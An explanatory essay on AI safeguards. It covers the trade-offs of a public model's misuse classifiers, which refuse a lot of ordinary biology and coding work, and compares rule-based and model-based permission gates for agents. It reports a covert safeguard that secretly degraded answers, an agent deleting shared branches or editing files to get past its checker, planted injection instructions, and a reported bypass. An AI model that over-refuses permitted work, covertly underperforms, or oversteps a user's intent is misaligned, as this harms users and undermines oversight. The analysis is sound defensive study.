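An operator who finds threats getting past a guard can lower its threshold, but the guard will then block more harmless messages too. How far to lower it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and people disagree about that by orders of magnitude.

The argument for wide blocking is strongest when a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that its model Claude Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not find anywhere else, and that such users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so a request's wording may not reveal its purpose. A biologist who gets a worse answer loses some time, which is a small harm compared with an epidemic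 that nobody can undo. Anthropic adds that without a broad classifier, it would have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Opponents of wide blocking reply that it shuts out the people who would do the most good with the model. Anthropic itself thinks AI's greatest opportunity to help the world is in biology and medicine. In cybersecurity, Anthropic cites a long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose software vulnerabilities. A blocked user can also switch to another company's model, or to an open one with no guard. If attackers and defenders both leave, the first company loses its chance to notice the attackers and makes the defenders' work harder.

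### The safety margin

Suppose a guard estimates that a request is harmful with probability *p*. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful request and *W* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × W < p × M, or equivalently p > W / (W + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong block, the guard should block any request with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, so the guard should block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Someone who worries about epidemics and someone who needs help with a vaccine can accept the same formula but choose very different thresholds.

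*M* should include only the harm that the guard could prevent. If an attacker can get the same answer from a weaker model, a miss adds much less harm. The formula also requires the guard's scores to be accurate probabilities, and they often aren't.

Anthropic describes its own choice in terms of a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks on purpose. The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

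| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
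| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Their work is legitimate, but Anthropic intends to block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Fable 5.1 defines false positives as blocked uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", so blocking this work would not count as one. A company can therefore report few false positives while blocking a lot of harmless work.

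### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Developers using the programming interface get a refusal by default but can choose to have Opus answer instead.

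Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of *sessions*. A session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and the classifiers flagged each one independently with probability *q*, the share of sessions with at least one flag would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁰, so a session rate of 5% would mean that only about 0.26% of requests were flagged. The session rate therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic reported for its earlier weapons classifiers. Like any refusal rate, it also includes correct blocks.

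Users soon complained that Fable 5 was refusing harmless requests, and Claburn (2026) collected some of their reports in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" was handed over to Opus, though the same question soon worked normally. Anthropic had expected such mistakes. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could and improve the safeguards afterwards.

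### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping other companies develop leading language models. If someone asked for help with the infrastructure for training such a model, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original description, which lists methods such as rewriting the prompt and steering the model's activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

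The hidden limits drew a much angrier reaction than the visible filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters frustrating but accepts that Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

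Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. In a statement reposted by frb1, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explains that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. An attacker who sees a block learns which wording to change. But a harmless user who gets a weakened answer from a hidden safeguard may blame the model or their own prompt and has no reason to report a mistake, which would make it harder for Anthropic to find out how many mistakes it was making. Researchers testing the model could also publish wrong results without knowing it.

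Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the launch and apologised. Opus 4.8 would now answer the flagged requests, with a notice to the user. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Suspension and return

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

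Anthropic investigated the Amazon report and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company had an interest in playing the incident down, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check the comparison with other models.

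The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well it stops hacking requests in general. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

If Haiku 4.5 could give the same help, blocking it in Fable 5 prevented very little harm, which doesn't seem to justify the extra false positives. However, the new classifier was part of the settlement that restored everyone's access to Fable 5. By then, Anthropic also risked the government withdrawing the whole model if the classifier failed to block a harmful request.

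*False Positives* describes reports that the classifiers interfered with ordinary work in C, C++ and Rust, especially when a file contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". "Unsafe" is a keyword in Rust, so programmers can't always avoid it. The BridgeMind project reran its coding tests after Fable 5 returned, and rentierdigital reports that 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind scored those nine as zero, and Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often this happened to programmers in general.

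In August, Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related *fallbacks*, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Fable 5 still hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

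Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the same biology safeguards and a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. It allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to start from those.

### How an average hides the people most affected

A rate for all traffic can be low even if a guard blocks nearly everything that one profession asks. Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions in a day, all of them harmless:

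| Users | Sessions | Share with a block | Sessions with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| Security staff | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 1% | 950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4.25% | 4,250 |

The company could truthfully say that its guard triggers in less than 5% of sessions, but biologists account for 42% of the sessions with a block and only 2% of all sessions. If they all moved to a competitor, the overall rate would fall to 2.5%, and the guard would seem to have improved.

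Tests of Fable 5 found large differences of this kind. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks in a broad set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, and on about 35% in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

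*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* measured over-blocking with 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5 received the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and was asked to reply with only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 received the same questions as a control. A program counted each usage-policy error as a block, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was a refusal.

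| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| University chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| University medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, which suggests that Fable 5's classifiers caused the blocks.

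The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, so the rates by subject are more useful, although 15 questions give only a rough estimate. The study highlights that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The difference between biology and mathematics is much too large to be chance. The classifiers blocked none of the computer security questions, but security staff may still have had trouble, because exam questions about security are very different from requests to test a system.

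Anthropic tested its cybersecurity classifiers on more realistic material: security-related sessions sampled from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The test depends on the language model's judgement of which sessions were defensive, and it leaves out anyone who had already stopped using Claude for security work.

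### Reducing the cost of a wrong block

Handing a refused request to another model lowers *W*, because the user still gets an answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56%. If Fable 5 was also 93.18% accurate on the questions it answered itself, it refused about 40% of all the questions.

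The handover lowers performance more on work where the stronger model has an advantage. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for tasks Opus took over, although one group of tasks may have been harder. Users also need to notice the switch. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded it in a separate log event, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model did the work.

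A narrower classifier helps everyone whose requests are clearly harmless, and they don't have to prove anything. The August update shows how much a hastily built classifier can be improved. But the update took weeks of work, and retraining can't help a classifier tell an honest researcher from an attacker if both would write the same request.

Appeals could help when a wrong block holds up a whole project. A person could examine the context and restore access, and the company could use the case as a training example. But an appeal is too slow for someone who wants one question answered, and users can appeal only if they know their request was blocked. Reviewers would also need records of the blocked exchange. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. However, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run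 its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions.

When a classifier can't tell from the text whether a request is harmless, the company can use verified access and check the person instead. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists a version of Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology restrictions and plans a similar arrangement for security staff. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 otherwise remains limited to vetted partners. Letting users state their profession in the prompt would be much less safe. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify.

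Vetting people takes time, and Anthropic planned to admit only a small number of researchers to its biology programme at first. A verified user can also misuse the model or lose control of an account, so the company still has to monitor use after it grants access. Students, independent researchers and small firms may find it hardest to qualify, even if their work is harmless. Anthropic also offers its business customers Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest patches for a person to review. These customers get some of the model's defensive value without being able to prompt it freely.

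## Should rules or a model decide what an agent may do?

A guard can often judge a message from its words alone, but it can tell much less from the wording of an action. The command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or a company's only copy of its accounts, and whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent thought of it. The guard also has to decide before the command runs, because a deletion takes effect immediately. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guards on this problem by putting each of 40 scenarios into four contexts with different authorisation, so a guard that looks only at the operation will get some of the 160 cases wrong.

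Supporters of rules want a program to decide what an agent may do, because the guard receives each action in a form that a program can test exactly. Supporters of judging models reply that the hard part is working out what the user wanted, which no exact test can do.

### A rule for refunds

To refund the broken kettle, the shop's assistant makes a tool call with a name and arguments, such as `refund(order=8841, amount=35, card="original")`. A program can compare the amount with a limit, such as 50, and get the same answer every time. It would reject a refund of 70 even if a planted instruction had led the agent to request one.

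Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, argue that tool calls are the natural place for strict rules because everything an agent does to the outside world passes through them. That holds only if the agent has no other way to act, and Toyoda and colleagues' count of fifteen paths shows that it often does. In a notation close to Progent's, this rule lets the assistant refund at most 50, and only to the card the customer paid with:

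```
allow refund when { amount <= 50 and card == "original" }
```

A separate program checks each call in four steps:

1. It collects the rules for the tool named `refund`.
2. It tests any rules that forbid calls. If one matches, it blocks the call.
3. It tests the rules that allow calls. For the kettle, both conditions are true, so the refund goes ahead.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

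After blocking an action, the program can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

The rule has gaps that a developer could easily overlook. If the kettle had cost 20, a doubled refund of 40 would pass. The program also checks each call separately, so the agent could pay 50 five times. The condition on the card works only if the payment program itself can identify the original card.

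### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language that can close some of these gaps. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they are all true. A refund rule could look like this:

```
rule @limit_refund
trigger refund
check exceeds_price_paid
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The developer writes `exceeds_price_paid` as a Python function. It can use the user's request and everything the agent has done so far, so it could add up earlier refunds on the same order and compare the total with the price. If the total exceeds the price, the agent pauses and asks a person. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

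AgentSpec allows any action that no rule matches, so if a developer forgets a rule, the agent can do something dangerous. Progent blocks unmatched actions, and a missing rule there stops the agent from doing something useful, which somebody will soon notice.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). For two kinds of risk the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's programs did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Excluding those two kinds of risk, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

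For an agent that controls a robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, across ten categories. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For a self-driving system, the rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average for the coding and robot agents, whose runs took about 25 and 10 seconds respectively.

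The researchers had written these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show how well rules stop dangers that have already been described. Having a model write the rules saves work but makes them less reliable. Rules from OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of the risky code in the part of the test set it had not seen, and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, they had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. o1's rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

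### Progent's changing permissions

A fixed policy also works poorly for agents that do many different tasks. An email assistant needs to send email if the user asks it to write to Alice, but not if the user only wants a summary of their inbox. For this reason, Shi and colleagues think existing policy languages, such as Amazon's Cedar, do not suit agents. In Progent, a language model drafts a new policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more.

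In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. Then the agent reads an email with a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that follows this instruction might propose allowing the agent to send email.

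Progent catches such changes by comparing the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, replacing P with P′ is a *narrowing* when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Any other change is an *expansion*. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Suppose the model changes the refund limit from 50 to 40. No amount is at most 40 and also above 50, so this is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. If the model changes the limit to 60, the solver can find an amount such as 55 that only the new rule allows. Progent then asks for approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the model that drafts the policy.

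Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents that handle tasks such as banking and email. On another test, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both tests, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. The attacks that still worked on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

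In these tests, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore resulted from the policies that GPT-4o drafted and the program that enforced them, not from the solver's guarantee. The first policy, without any updates, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

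Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have fairly little to do. But the guarantee depends on the quality of that review. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted instructions could lead Progent's update step to relax the policy, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several suitable ones.

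### What users do with permission rules

Anthropic's Claude Code is a commercial product that uses rules. In its manual mode, it requires the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, and a company can set defaults for its staff. A rule that allows a code formatter is narrow, but `Bash(python:*)` allows nearly everything, even though it looks specific, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

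By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

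Other restrictions can't be expressed as permission rules. Developers often put instructions for Claude Code, such as "never commit secrets", in a file named CLAUDE.md. A permission rule can match a command or a file path, but it doesn't check the content for secrets. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a classifier to estimate that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the security instructions in such files. Comparison with human labels showed that this estimate was too high.

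A user's intent is even harder to capture in a rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and deletes those that match a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule could forbid all deletions on the server, but it would also block the ones the user wanted.

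### Approval fatigue

Asking the user to approve each action is unreliable because people who see hundreds of prompts stop reading them. In Anthropic's August data, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model makes the decision, blocked the command in 937 cases (89%).

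The testers might have been more careful with their own code than in an environment set up for the study. The experiment also used obvious dangers and did not measure how many harmless commands either method would block. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points is so large that such differences could shrink it considerably without closing it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have used different modes for different kinds of work, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

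### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks on long tasks. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

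Auto mode applies fixed rules first. Claude may read files and search code without further checks, because these actions change nothing. The user's own rules also apply, except that auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Claude may edit files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that the user can later review and undo the changes. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

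The classifier is a language model with a written policy, and it judges actions in two stages. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage judges the same material but reasons before answering. The policy has more than twenty rules on what to block, such as sending internal data to outsiders or disabling logs, and a short list of exceptions. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the specific action, and it is not enough that the action helps with the user's goal.

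The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the tools. This keeps Claude from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps instructions planted in a web page or file from reaching the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, adding the missing material made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. The drawback of leaving it out is that if a user writes "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job ID or invented it.

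When Claude delegates work to another agent, that agent receives Claude's instructions as if they came from a user, so anything Claude asks for would seem authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when Claude hands it over and reviews the second agent's actions before the results come back.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode prompts the user. If no user is available, it stops the session.

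### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on calls from its own employees' work, on real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| What the test measured | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless real calls blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
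| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted a vague request as permission. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

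If one call in a thousand were dangerous, auto mode would block about 8 dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000. Most of its blocks would be wrong, but the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrong block.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether the destination of an upload is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode before and after these changes, and the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, even without permission checks, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

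These safeguards mostly protect the user from the agent's mistakes and from outsiders. They do much less to restrict what the user can have the agent do. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every call in its test when the instruction came from the user's input.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about how far Claude could go. The requests involved deleting code branches, cancelling jobs on a computer cluster, restarting services or deleting stored files. The wording ranged from an exact command to a hint such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The researchers also varied how many targets a request might cover and whether a mistake would affect a live system.

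Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
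| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 93 file edits explain only part of the gap between the miss rate in this test and Anthropic's 17%. Files inside the project folder recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When Claude couldn't find the usual command, it edited those files directly, which auto mode allows without a check. Excluding these edits lowers the miss rate by about 11 percentage points, but it is still 53 points above Anthropic's figure.

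Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, such as two jobs whose names differ by one letter. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. This sample probably favoured conspicuous actions, because someone had to notice them first.

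The two tests also used different labels. Ji and colleagues derived the permitted targets mechanically from the ticket number, the owner and the system named in each request. Claude Opus then judged every action against those targets, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. By this standard, cancelling a colleague's job is unsafe even if the command looks ordinary. The classifier often lacked the information to identify the job's owner, because auto mode hides the results of Claude's searches from it.

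Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's. They tested one model, ran each request once, and measured auto mode as it was in April 2026. Deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate would still be 64% without that kind of work.

The test also shows that a guard can add little when it has to infer what the user meant. Claude completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks safely with permission checks turned off and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks. On live systems, the classifier caught more unsafe actions than elsewhere, but its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It seems to have flagged more actions of every kind without getting much better at distinguishing permitted targets from forbidden ones.

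Anthropic's later changes may have improved these results. However, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a version of Claude Code from several months later, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skipped the classifier. This exemption is itself a fixed rule. It works well for ordinary source code, where a bad edit is easy to undo, but badly for projects in which changing a file changes a running system.

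### Which decisions suit each method

Rules suit limits that people can state in advance and that a program can check with the data it has, such as the largest refund an agent may issue or the servers it may contact. Using a model to compare a refund with the limit would only add a chance of error.

Rules that forbid actions are also safer to write than rules that allow them. When a forbidding rule is too broad, the agent gets stuck and the user notices, but the user may never discover an overly broad allowing rule, such as `Bash(python:*)`, because the agent runs smoothly. Auto mode is right to ignore such rules, and developers who use rules alone need to keep the allowed list narrow.

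A judging model is more useful than rules when permission depends on what the user meant and people can tolerate its mistakes. It can recognise that a request to tidy up a project does not cover publishing the code, even if nobody thought to forbid that. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that a judging model should not be the only protection when the permitted and forbidden targets look alike. If a database already records who owns each job, a program can check the owner before cancelling anything, without using a model.

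Companies can also write hard denies, which list actions that auto mode should never approve, even if a user asks. The classifier applies these, so a model still has to recognise that an action is banned. A company that needs certainty would have to enforce the ban outside the classifier, for instance by giving the agent an account that cannot delete anything.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. They are more likely to review them well if they get few approval requests. In the shop, a model could judge whether the customer is asking for a refund or a replacement kettle. For refunds of up to 50, a program could check the price and any earlier refunds, then pay the original card. Staff would see only the larger claims.
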